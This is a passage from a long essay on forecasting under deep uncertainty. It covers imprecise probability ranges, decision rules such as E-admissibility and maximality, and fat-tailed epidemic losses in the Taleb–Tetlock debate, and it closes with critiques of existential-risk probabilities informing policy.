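The economist Daniel Ellsberg published the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. The chance of drawing a red marble is 1/3, but the chance of drawing a blue one could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

The theory of imprecise probability describes a person's belief with a set of probability functions. Each function gives a number to every event, and philosophers often picture the functions as members of a committee. In the urn case, every member gives red 1/3. One member gives blue 0 and yellow 2/3, another gives each of them 1/3, and so on. The lower probability of an event is the smallest number that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest:

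lower P(A) = min p(A), upper P(A) = max p(A), over all p in the set

If the set has no smallest or largest value, mathematicians use the limit. The upper probability of an event is 1 minus the lower probability that it does not happen. When new evidence arrives, forecasters update each member of the set by Bayes' rule, and the updated members form the new set.

We can picture a person's range of probabilities as a committee whose members each assign a single probability to every event. The person holds only the opinions that all the members share. If the members disagree about whether blue is likelier than red, the person has no opinion, which is different from thinking the two are equally likely. Someone who thinks two bets are exactly equal in value will choose the first if you add a penny to its prize, but someone who can't compare the bets may still be unable to compare them after you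 add the penny.

Ellsberg's example involves two choices, the first between bets 1 and 2 and the second between bets 3 and 4:

| Bet | Wins $100 if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | blue | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
| 4 | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose bet 1 over bet 2 and then bet 4 over bet 3, but no single set of probabilities for the three colours fits both choices. Preferring bet 1 implies that red is more likely than blue. Bets 3 and 4 both win on yellow, so preferring bet 4 implies that blue is more likely than red. A range of probabilities explains the pattern, because the chances of winning are known for bets 1 and 4 but not for bets 2 and 3.

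These choices aren't necessarily rational, and some experiments have found the pattern less often than others. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer another explanation: people suspect a trick. Someone offering a bet on blue may know that the urn contains very little of it, and a person who uses a single probability would also be wary of that. The urn example is more convincing as an argument that ranges can describe evidence, since all you know about blue is that its share is between 0 and 2/3.

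### What the two ends leave out

A published range usually gives only the lower and upper probability, which can leave out information contained in the full set of probabilities. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, shows this with a football match. Suppose a fan judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These judgements put the chance of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3. But someone who saw only those ranges would have to allow a 1/3 chance of a win and a 1/2 chance of a draw, which contradicts the fan's second judgement.

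Losing this information affects later reasoning. If the fan learns that the home team did not lose, the chance that it won is at least 1/2. Someone working from the ranges alone could say only that it is at least 2/5. Similarly, a forecaster could give overlapping ranges for asteroids and aliens while being sure that an asteroid disaster is more likely than an alien one, and readers could not tell this from the ranges.

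A wide range doesn't always mean there is little evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses tell you that a coin is biased, one towards heads and the other towards tails, your range may be wide although you have plenty of evidence. A forecaster who publishes a wide range should therefore say whether the evidence is missing or conflicting.

### How exact figures produce a range

Sometimes a range follows from exact figures by arithmetic. Take Samotsvety's 22% for a natural pandemic and 12% for a third world war. The chance that both happen in the same decade can't exceed 12%, the smaller figure. It could be as low as zero, because the two could in principle exclude each other. Multiplying them gives 2.6%, but that assumes the two are unrelated, and a war could easily spread disease. In general, if p(X) and p(Y) are known,

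max(0, p(X) + p(Y) − 1) ≤ p(X and Y) ≤ min(p(X), p(Y))

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the contest and multiplied, wrongly treating connected stages as independent. If Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each stage taken alone, and you know nothing about how the stages are connected, his chance of surviving all six could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

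A forecaster who turns ignorance into one number by spreading probability evenly must also choose what to spread it over. Suppose geologists can say only that a certain kind of eruption happens once every 100 to 10,000 years. A forecaster who treats all waiting times in that range as equally likely gets an average chance of 0.047% a year. Another, with the same information, treats all yearly chances from 0.01% to 1% as equally likely and gets 0.505%, about eleven times as high. A forecaster who reports "between 0.01% and 1%" doesn't have to choose between years and rates.

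### Thirteen thousand attacks

The blogger titotal makes a practical version of this case in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. One example is terrorism, chosen because the records are unusually good. Researchers listed more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and counted the deaths in each. The results fit a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by a constant factor. The blogger extended this pattern to an attack that would kill everyone, and got a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause human extinction in the next 50 years.

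titotal advises readers not to take this number very seriously. The line fits the data over three powers of ten, and the extrapolation covers seven more. If the true line curves down very slightly, the answer could be a thousand times lower. The slope was not even constant over the 50 years, and varied between 1.5 and 3. Two lines with those slopes that left the data at the same point would be about 30 billion times apart by the time they reached extinction (10 to the power of 1.5 × 7). A statistician could calculate a neat interval for the slope over the whole period and miss most of this uncertainty.

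Guesses about probabilities also lack natural limits. Someone who has no idea how many people live in Tanzania still knows that the answer is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, but a guess about extinction could be wrong by a factor of a billion. The wording of the question can also change the answer enormously. titotal cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which college graduates gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100. When the researchers instead mentioned some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" chance, the median was 1 in 15 million. Most of these people probably had no probability in mind before the survey.

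This is good evidence against taking such point estimates literally, but it is a problem for ranges too. People who answer 5% to one question and 1 in 15 million to another would presumably also give different ranges. In titotal's example of false humility, a man who knows nothing about volcanoes guesses a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years, because 1% would sound overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. Answering "between 0% and 5%" would be no better, since the upper end comes from the same mistake.

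titotal concludes that numbers like these are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. Defenders of ranges don't go that far, since they think a range can still guide some decisions.

### A $100 million programme

Suppose a $100 million programme would certainly prevent an event that kills a million people, and the government values each life at $10 million. The event would cost $10 trillion, so the programme breaks even when the chance of the event is

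$100 million / $10 trillion = 0.001%

or 1 in 100,000. No such guaranteed programme exists for pandemics or aliens, but assuming one makes it possible to see what the probability contributes to the decision. The table uses Samotsvety's forecasts for the decade.

| Probability used | Expected loss prevented | Worth $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, lowest forecast (10%) | $1 trillion | Yes |
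| Pandemic, highest forecast (30%) | $3 trillion | Yes |
| Aliens, lowest forecast (0.00000025%) | $25,000 | No |
| Aliens, geometric mean (0.00014%) | $14 million | No |
| Aliens, arithmetic mean (0.033%) | $3.3 billion | Yes |
| Aliens, highest forecast (0.1%) | $10 billion | Yes |

The forecasters' disagreement about pandemics doesn't affect the decision, but their disagreement about aliens does. A minister who uses the geometric mean will reject the programme, and one who uses the arithmetic mean will think it extremely good value. A range of probabilities from 0.00000025% to 0.1% includes both means. That range is the spread of three people's forecasts, so using it this way means treating the forecasters as the committee in the theory.

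### Three rules for choosing

The minister can't simply choose the option with the highest expected value, because each committee member calculates different expected values. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed many other decision rules.

Under the most cautious of the common rules, the minister works out the worst expected result of each option across the whole set of probabilities, then chooses the option whose worst result is best. The programme costs $100 million under every probability. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $25,000 to $10 billion. Since $100 million is less than $10 billion, the minister should buy the programme.

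Under this rule, only the highest alien forecast matters. The minister should be willing to pay up to $10 billion even if a thousand more forecasters join and all say 1 in 400 million. The top forecast for the shutdown of a simulated universe was 3%, so the same rule would justify spending up to $300 billion to prevent it.

The rule's result also depends on how analysts enter the losses. They often measure a programme's benefits relative to doing nothing, which they enter as zero. The losses from an invasion then no longer count against doing nothing, while the worst expected result of the alien programme is a loss of almost $100 million, so the rule favours doing nothing. Anyone who uses this rule has to enter the full losses for each option. Ordinary expected values don't have this problem, because subtracting the same thing from both options never changes which one is higher.

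E-admissibility, a rule from the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that is best under at least one probability in the set. The programme is best for any probability above 0.001%, and doing nothing is best for any probability below that. The range for alien invasion includes probabilities both above and below 0.001%, so the rule allows the minister to choose either option.

Maximality allows any option unless a single alternative is better under every probability in the set. To compare two options, Walley subtracts the second from the first and finds the lowest expected value of the difference. If it is positive, the first option is better under every probability. For the programme minus doing nothing, the lowest expected value is about −$100 million. For doing nothing minus the programme, it is −$9.9 billion. Neither is positive, so again the minister may do either.

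E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are only two options, but they can disagree when there is a third. For example, the third option might be a cheaper programme that costs $60 million and has a 50% chance of preventing the invasion. No probability makes it the best of the three. Even at the break-even probability, its expected cost is $110 million, against $100 million for each of the others. E-admissibility therefore rules it out. Maximality allows it, because it is better than the full programme if the risk is tiny and better than doing nothing if the risk is large.

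### Honest advice or no advice

A minister who asks whether to buy protection and is told that either choice is acceptable might reasonably feel let down. The philosopher Jon Williamson argues that decision rules of this kind lead to paralysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the theory is supposed to represent options that can't be compared, so it is no objection that some turn out that way. But a minister who fails to decide has in effect declined to buy the programme, and one who may choose either option at every decision could refuse both of Elga's bets.

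Still, the single number for aliens determined the decision only because of the averaging method someone chose. A minister could learn that from the range, but not from 0.00014% alone. The range for pandemics is just as useful, because it shows that no panelist's estimate would change the decision.

Disagreement matters more as protection becomes more expensive. Of the 14 ranges published in Samotsvety's table, only those for aliens and solar storms extend both above and below the break-even probability for a $100 million programme, although the range for the simulated universe starts exactly there. If the programme cost $100 billion, the break-even probability would be 1%, and five ranges would extend both above and below it.

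The best advice in the alien case is probably more specific than "do either". Almost all of the expected loss comes from the forecaster who said 1 in 1,000. If that forecast has more than about a 1% chance of being right, the average probability is above 0.001% and the programme is worth buying. So the minister can focus on whether it does. People who prefer single numbers will say that anyone can judge whether a 1 in 1,000 forecast, given without a reason, deserves 1% of their confidence. A strict defender of ranges will say that the evidence doesn't settle even that. That claim is more plausible for the probability of an invasion than for the 1% weight, because the minister can question the forecaster.

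### Justifying the ends

A forecaster who gives a range because they can't justify one exact number has to justify two instead. If the evidence about aliens is too thin to support 1 in 740,000, it is also too thin to support a lower end of 1 in 400 million or an upper end of 1 in 1,000. The forecaster could give a range for each end, but those ranges would have ends to justify too. Williamson calls this an "uncertainty escalator" and thinks people should use a single probability.

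The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a model should be as detailed as its purpose requires. For example, you can ignore the moon when calculating a cannonball's path, but not when calculating tides. On this view, people should use sets of probabilities when single ones leave out something important, and needn't use sets of sets. That seems right, but it also means a single probability is good enough for many purposes.

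A more concrete reply is that, under E-admissibility and maximality, each end of the range only has to be on the correct side of the break-even point. In the $100 million example, the lowest pandemic forecast could be 1% instead of 10%, and the lowest alien forecast could be one in a trillion, without changing what the minister may do. This reply doesn't help people who follow the worst-case rule, because the upper end determines how much they should spend.

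Forecasters have trouble learning from experience where the ends of a range should be, because no strictly proper scoring rule for imprecise probabilities exists. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) extends this result. One compromise is to give a range and mark a best guess inside it. Lyon (2017) does this and presents evidence that it can make aggregated forecasts more accurate.

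Very wide ranges have another problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Suppose you know nothing about a coin and your range for heads runs from 0% to 100%. After 24 heads in a row, you still can't rule out that the coin lands heads one time in 10,000. If your range must include every chance you can't rule out, it will still run from 0% to 100% however many times you toss the coin.

The usual answer is to start with a slightly narrower range. Suppose your range for a hypothesis is 1% to 99%, and you find three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The range becomes 91% to 99.999%. If the lower end had started at 0.001%, it would have risen only to about 1%. The choice of lower end therefore determines how fast a person can learn. This also counts against the strictest version of Joyce's principle, because someone who refuses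 to believe anything that goes beyond the evidence can end up unable to learn from it.

### When learning widens the range

The philosopher Roger White pointed out a stranger effect in 2010. Suppose you know nothing about a claim, so your range for it runs from 0% to 100%. A friend who knows whether it is true takes a fair coin and writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the coin's design so that you can't tell which side is heads, and tosses it. It lands with the claim facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

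Before the toss, your probability of heads was 50%. Now that you have seen the claim land face up, you know that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so heads must be exactly as likely as the claim. If a committee member gives the claim probability c, the chance that the claim lands face up is ½c + ½(1 − c), which is ½. The chance that the claim is true and the coin lands heads is ½c. Dividing ½c by ½ gives c, the member's new probability of heads. Because c runs from 0% to 100% across the committee, your probability of heads has spread from exactly 50% to that whole range.

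Statisticians call this dilation. White finds it absurd, because seeing a claim you know nothing about doesn't seem to tell you anything about a fair coin. Worse, your probability would also have spread into a range if the denial of the claim had landed face up. You knew this before the toss, so it is odd that your earlier probability was so exact.

Defenders reply that what you saw is relevant, but you don't know in which direction. If the claim were "you have won the lottery" and it landed face up, you would be almost sure that the coin had landed tails, because your friend almost certainly wrote "you have not won" on the heads side. When you know nothing about the claim, some committee members become surer of heads and others surer of tails. A member who gives the claim 20% moves to 20% for heads after seeing the claim, and to 80% after seeing its denial. These average to 50%, so no member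 expects to change their mind in a particular direction. The two outcomes look identical only if you record the ends of the range and not which member holds which probability.

Groups of experts can react to news in much the same way. If a laboratory leak infects nobody, some experts will take it as a sign that accidents are common, and others as a sign that the safety measures work. Experts who began with similar forecasts may end up far apart, even if none of them reasoned badly.

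Dilation is also one reason people who follow the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid information. Suppose you can buy a ticket for $4 that pays $10 if the coin landed heads. Before you look, the chance of heads is 50% and the ticket has an expected profit of $1, so you would buy it. After you look, your lowest probability for heads is 0, so the worst expected result is a loss of $4 and you would refuse the ticket. Knowing this in advance, you would pay up to $1 not to look.

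## The case for a curve of losses instead of one probability

The calculations for the $100 million programme assumed that a pandemic or an alien invasion would kill exactly a million people, though either could kill far more. Some critics therefore think the choice between "22%" and "10% to 30%" matters little, and want forecasters to publish a distribution of possible outcomes instead.

The most combative of these critics is Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, a book about rare events with huge consequences. His main opponent is his former co-author Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research team identified the superforecasters.

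### Binary and vanilla predictions

In *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, Taleb and Tetlock (2013) separated yes-or-no predictions, which they called "binary", from predictions about quantities that can take many values, which they called "vanilla", the options trader's word for an ordinary contract with an open-ended payout. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* reprints some of their examples. Only one person can win a presidential election, but a company correctly predicted to be profitable may earn $1 or $10 billion. Before 1914, a few observers saw that Europe's great powers might go to war, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill 20 million people.

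Taleb and Tetlock warned that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing, so they estimate the probability of a war when they need to know how bad it could be. They also warned that using a yes-or-no bet to protect against an open-ended loss can be disastrous. A hospital group that buys a contract paying $10 million if a pandemic kills at least a million people gets the same $10 million if it kills 50 million.

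Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, accused economists and decision scientists of treating binary forecasts and payoffs as interchangeable. Even if experiments show that people overestimate the probability of rare events, people may not be spending too much on protection, because they may also be underestimating the losses.

### The loss beyond the threshold

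Let X be the number of deaths and K a threshold, such as a million. P_K is the probability that X is greater than K. G_K is the part of the expected loss that comes from outcomes above K:

G_K = ∫ x f(x) dx, for x from K upwards

where f(x) is the probability density of each death toll. (To measure money or some other harm, replace x with a function g(x) for the damage done.) Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, split G_K into two parts:

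G_K = K × P_K + ∫ P_x dx, for x from K upwards

Let P_x be the probability that an event kills at least x people. The expected deaths from events that kill at least K people have two parts: K × P_K, and the sum of P_x over every x above K. With Samotsvety's 22% for a natural pandemic and K at a million, the first part is 220,000 expected deaths. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives only this part and omits the expected deaths beyond the first million.

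The size of the rest depends on how quickly larger disasters become rarer. In a Pareto tail, the usual model of a fat tail, the probability that a disaster which has passed K will also pass some larger x is (K/x)^α. The number α is the tail index, and a smaller index means a fatter tail. When α is above 1, the second part of the formula comes to P_K × K/(α − 1), so the mean toll of a disaster that passes K is

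αK/(α − 1)

When α is 1 or less, the sum never stops growing and the mean is infinite. The table puts K at a million deaths.

| Tail index | Median toll, once past a million | Mean toll, once past a million | Chance that it also passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 million | 3 million | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | 1.9 million | 11 million | 0.6% |
| 1 | 2 million | infinite | 1% |
| 0.5 | 4 million | infinite | 10% |

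A forecaster could put the chance of passing a million deaths at 22% in every row. The typical disaster is nearly the same size whether the index is 1.5 or 1.1, but the mean is almost four times as high at 1.1. The probability and the expected loss can also move in opposite directions. If the chance of passing a million deaths fell from 22% to 11% while the index fell from 1.5 to 1.1, expected deaths would rise from 660,000 to 1.2 million.

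Small errors in the probability also turn into large errors in the death toll. To find the toll that a disaster has probability P of passing, turn the Pareto formula round:

K = L × P^(−1/α)

where L is a constant that sets the scale. At an index of 0.5 the exponent is −2, so an error of a factor of 2 in the probability becomes a factor of 4 in the toll. Suppose a government wants to prepare for the pandemic that has a 1% chance of happening in the next decade. If the chance of passing a million is 22%, that pandemic kills 484 million people. If the chance is 11%, it kills 121 million. Both probabilities lie inside Samotsvety's published range.

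### "Masquerade"

In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo applied the argument to COVID-19. They were responding to the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, who had called for better data before governments took drastic measures and later complained that pandemic forecasts had failed. Taleb and his co-authors thought the forecasters and their critics were both wrong, because a single predicted death toll describes a pandemic poorly even when it turns out to be correct.

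Their reason is the law of large numbers, by which the average of many observations settles near the true mean. A distribution with a tail index of 1 or below has no finite mean. Between 1 and 2, the average settles, but very slowly. At an index of about 1.13 (roughly the pattern in which 20% of people own 80% of the wealth), an average needs about 100 trillion observations to be as reliable as one from 30 observations of a bell curve. As a rule of thumb, they regard anything with an index of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice.

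They also explained why epidemics should have such tails. An infection grows by multiplying, so its size is roughly e^r, where r is its total growth. If r has a thin-tailed exponential distribution, in which the chance that r exceeds any value y is e^(−y/2), then the chance that e^r exceeds x is the chance that r exceeds ln x, which is x^(−1/2). Thin-tailed uncertainty about growth therefore gives the epidemic's size a Pareto tail with an index of 0.5.

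The probability of passing a threshold is much easier to deal with because it always lies between 0 and 1, and the Brier score suits it well. Taleb and colleagues thought this was why tournament organisers ask yes-or-no questions, and they called the use of such tournaments to assess tail risks a "masquerade". They pointed out that insurers hedge with expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a threshold. They recommended extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the shape of a tail from the largest observations. Dutch engineers use it to decide how high to build sea dykes.

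### Twenty-five centuries of epidemics

The evidence for forecasting a curve of losses comes mainly from *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020), which lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people. They run from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, which had killed about 133,500 people at the time. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. Four outbreaks (the Black Death, the plague of Justinian, the influenza of 1918–20 and HIV/AIDS) account for about four fifths of the deaths on the list.

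The two researchers fitted a tail distribution to the epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, about a third of the list, and estimated a tail index of about 0.6. An index below 1 implies an infinite mean. The estimate is imprecise, since 1 is only 1.2 standard errors away. But the index stayed below 1 when they altered every death toll at random by up to 20%, and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at random, repeating each test 10,000 times.

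No disease can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. To account for this, Cirillo and Taleb replaced each death toll with a larger number, using a formula that hardly changes small tolls but sends a toll equal to the world's population, then 7.7 billion, to infinity. The Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 138.7 million, while a toll of 7 billion would become about 18.5 billion. They fitted a tail with no upper limit to these larger numbers and converted the results back, so the model's death tolls never exceed 7.7 billion.

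Cirillo and Taleb estimated a mean toll of 20.1 million for epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, while the actual epidemics of that size averaged 13.9 million. They concluded that the historical average understates the risk, since the record happens to contain nothing worse than the Black Death. The gap may be larger than they said. Their published parameters, applied directly to epidemics above 200,000 deaths, give a mean of about 57 million. Rescaling the tail to cover the whole list first gives 20.1 million, but that would be the mean for all 72 epidemics, not just the largest third.

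The form of the cap also affects the mean, and nobody has data that could show which form is right. For a Pareto tail that starts at a million deaths with an index of 0.6, the mean is about 53 million deaths if you rule out tolls above 7.7 billion, and about 88 million if you treat every such toll as the death of everyone on Earth.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, analysed the same 72 epidemics and doubted that they prove a Pareto tail. A log-normal curve, the kind that reproduces Samotsvety's solar-storm range, fits them just as well. Its tail eventually falls off faster than any Pareto tail, so its mean is finite without a cap. A statistical test on the 21 largest epidemics favoured the Pareto tail, but it gave much the same result on artificial data that Corral had drawn from a log-normal curve. The estimated tail index also depends on where the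 tail is assumed to start. It is 0.34 if the tail starts at 33,000 deaths, 0.45 if it starts at 360,000, and above 1 for the very highest starting points, as it would be if the true curve were log-normal.

Corral also complained that the list was missing epidemics. It contains one event between 737 and 1485, the Black Death, and about one every two years after 2000. A history of epidemics in Spain alone supplied ten more with over 10,000 deaths each. Dropping entries at random, as Cirillo and Taleb did, can't make up for epidemics that nobody wrote down or that the compilers overlooked. Corral still thought a Pareto tail was plausible in theory. If governments respond to a large epidemic until each case infects about one other person, a simple model of contagion gives a tail index of 0.5.

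The disagreement makes little difference to how worried a planner should be. Corral asked how many people an epidemic should be expected to kill in total once it has killed a million. The 18 recorded epidemics that got that far killed 21 million people on average. Both curves give a much higher expected total, 109 million for the log-normal and infinity for the Pareto tail. The log-normal curve isn't fat-tailed in the strict statistical sense, but its largest events still dominate its average.

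Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, built a better record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, leaving out any that vaccines or effective treatments had ended. They also used a different measure, intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population. Intensity has no fixed ceiling, so they didn't need a cap. They found a tail index of 0.71 over nearly four powers of ten, so an epidemic ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

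Marani et al. also estimated that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years, and one as intense as COVID-19 about once in 59. The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in 2023. Likelier, a website that collects risk estimates, attributes the correction to a coding error that inflated the probabilities, so the true intervals are probably longer.

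The more recent *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) uses simulated outbreaks of influenza, new coronaviruses and diseases such as Ebola to estimate a 2% to 3% yearly chance of a death toll like COVID-19's. A summary by the Center for Global Development, the think tank that published the work, gives a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills about 10 million people, or 35% a decade. Samotsvety's forecasters started from four pandemics in a century and gave only a 22% chance of a pandemic a tenth of that size.

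The simulations also show how many deaths the threshold leaves out. Multiplying the 4.2% annual probability by the 10 million threshold gives 420,000 deaths a year. Madhav and colleagues put the yearly average for all respiratory pandemics at 2.5 million, about six times as many. Smaller outbreaks account for some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from pandemics that kill far more than 10 million.

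### Tetlock's reply

In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that Taleb had misunderstood the purpose of the tournaments, which were not designed to measure tails. The US intelligence agencies wanted analysts to give better answers to questions that would be settled soon, so that forecasters could learn from the results. The organisers avoided hopeless or trivial questions and chose ones whose outcomes experts had judged in advance to be 10% to 90% likely. For example, they asked whether Bashar al-Assad's government would fall in 2013 and how many people would die in naval clashes in the South China Sea.

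On more than 400 such questions over four years, the team's Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of the control group, the rival research teams, and a prediction market of analysts with access to secret information. Tetlock and his co-authors compared Taleb's dismissal to scorning someone who improves human eyesight by 30% because people still can't see predators miles away. They also noted that Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier tournaments, which were scored by the same method, when the results embarrassed political experts.

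This selection of questions limits some of the evidence for precise forecasts. Friedman and colleagues found that superforecasters gain from saying 3% instead of "remote", but they used forecasts from the same tournaments. A superforecaster's 3% was usually a correction to a question writer's guess of at least 10%. Such a correction is easier to get right than a 3% forecast for something that has never happened.

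The reply's main argument is that forecasters should try to tell real threats from false ones, while policymakers decide how strong a warning must be to raise an alarm. A policymaker who is especially worried about missing a threat can set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. Better forecasters reduce the losses from missed threats and false alarms at every threshold. Tetlock and his co-authors illustrated this with rough curves based on the tournament results.

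| Share of real events that set off the alarm | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false alarm rate is the share of non-events that set off the alarm. On this account, Taleb wants policymakers to move down the table and Tetlock wants to lower the numbers in it, so the two programmes can be combined.

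The figures assume that the events are fairly common. Suppose instead that a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, and that superforecasters could still do as well as the top row. In 100,000 years there would be about 100 disasters. The alarm would sound before 50 of them, and also in about 16,000 years when nothing happened, which is about 320 false alarms for every correct one. With ordinary forecasters, there would be about 620. Even with superforecasters, a government would probably learn to ignore the alarm.

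Tetlock and colleagues accepted a version of this, writing that there are good statistical reasons to expect the gains from their methods to fall toward zero as events become rarer. The standard measure of skill in such tables also becomes unstable in a fat-tailed world. But neither side knew how rare an event has to be before better forecasting stops helping, since no one had tested it. Tetlock and colleagues mentioned plans for the research that led to a later tournament on existential risk.

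They also applied to precaution Friedman and colleagues' point about foreign policy, that decisions already rest on judgements of probability. Taleb and his co-authors had conceded in 2020 that some claims of risk are frivolous, and had limited their call for precaution to threats that multiply and endanger whole systems, but someone still has to decide which threats those are. If officials refuse to judge how likely a threat is, anyone who can invent a frightening one can block genetically modified crops or a particle collider.

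I think the reply is strongest on how to choose which outbreaks to respond to. A tail index describes how bad epidemics are once they start, and it is the same for a virus that has infected three people as for one that has infected 30,000. A government choosing which outbreak to respond to needs some idea of which will spread. Tetlock and his co-authors asked what a careful US president would have done in late 2019 on hearing that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%, and whether a good record of past forecasts would have made the president more likely to listen.

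They agreed with Taleb about method, though. To assess a war between the United States and China that could kill millions, they would ask forecasters for a whole distribution of outcomes and score it with a rule such as the logarithmic score.

### The 2023 answer

Taleb, Richman and their co-authors rejected the proposed reconciliation. They denied that the 2013 paper had called the two approaches complementary, and said Taleb had refused to join the intelligence agencies' tournament because the two were incompatible. They argued that a probability of passing a threshold and an expected loss belong to different mathematical classes, since the first always has a thin tail and the second may not, and that skill at forecasting the first is therefore no evidence of skill at forecasting the second.

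They added that events in fat-tailed fields have no natural definition. A "war" can kill 200 people or a million, so a probability of war has no fixed meaning. Even with an exact threshold, a small error in the probability can correspond to an enormous error in the toll, as in the factor-of-4 example. They also asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% had ever made a practical difference.

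Some of this goes too far, because a good forecast of P_K does help in estimating G_K, the expected loss beyond K. G_K is P_K multiplied by the mean toll of the disasters that pass K, so if the probability doubles and the mean toll stays the same, the expected loss doubles. The forecast helps little when estimates of the mean toll vary much more than estimates of the probability, as they do for pandemics. Samotsvety's lowest and highest forecasts of the probability differ by a factor of three. Corral's estimate of the mean toll of epidemics that pass a million deaths is 21 million, 109 million or infinite, depending on how the same 72 epidemics are treated.

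Tetlock's side also asked Taleb, who works with an investment firm that sells protection against market crashes, to publish how well that protection had paid. Taleb and colleagues asked why superforecasters weren't rich. Neither answer would show whether a forecaster can estimate the chance of a pandemic.

### What a forecaster would have to publish

Taleb's objection applies to a probability range as much as to a point estimate. Replacing 22% with "10% to 30%" admits uncertainty about whether a pandemic will pass a million deaths, and leaves the reader to guess whether it would then kill two million or 200 million. An outcome distribution answers that question. It can be rough. A forecaster who gives the probabilities of passing two thresholds has already said something about the tail, because dividing the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities by the logarithm of the ratio of the thresholds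 gives the tail index between them:

α = ln(P₁/P₂) / ln(K₂/K₁)

The forecasters who gave bird flu a 20% chance of killing more than 120,000 people and a 10% chance of killing more than a million implied a tail index of about 0.33. Sentinel's forecasts of a damaging cyberattack, 14% for more than $15 billion and 5% for more than $78 billion, imply about 0.62. Both are below 1, so the expected loss would be infinite if the pattern continued past the last threshold. The forecasters probably didn't intend that, and a good published curve would show where they think the pattern stops.

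A curve of this kind still has the problem that Taleb's side stressed, which is that its far end lies beyond anything in the record. Estimates at thresholds of one million and ten million don't show what happens at a billion. Forecasters can give a range for the tail index, as they can for a probability, and if they average over that range, the fattest tail they take seriously will account for most of the expected loss.

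Even a rough estimate of severity can reverse a decision that seemed to depend only on probability. The $100 million programme against alien invasion broke even at a probability of 1 in 100,000, so the geometric mean of the three forecasts, 1 in 740,000, was too low to justify it. But if an invasion that killed more than a million people would kill 11 million on average, the programme breaks even at 1 in 1.1 million, and the same forecast is high enough to justify it.

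## The case for keeping such numbers out of policy

The forecast that could justify spending $100 million on protection from aliens came from three people, one of whom commented only "lol no". Some critics think a number with so little support should not influence such a decision, whether it is a point estimate, a range or a curve. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case about forecasts of human extinction in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept such forecasts as research or as a help to private companies, and object only to governments relying on them. They also largely agree with Scott Alexander that a unique event can have a probability.

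Suppose someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take this seriously without seeing the evidence. The essay argues that people forget to ask for evidence in debates about AI because most of the probabilities they encounter come from a sound method, so writing a guess as a percentage makes it look more reliable.

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. One is to point to past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which accident records it uses, but that is accurate enough for setting prices. For extinction by AI, people have used animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as past cases, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

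Another way to justify a precise probability is to have a theory. Sherlock Holmes can put the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the man is looking for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

The last is a proven track record, which lets forecasters ask for trust without explaining their reasoning. But a track record only justifies that trust if the skill carries over from one subject to another. A forecaster who had called many elections correctly would persuade nobody by announcing, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year. The essay also calculates that habitually overstating tiny risks barely affects a forecaster's score. It notes that forecasts of extinction by AI differ by a factor of 100 or more, even among people who have studied the question.

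### Why asteroids pass

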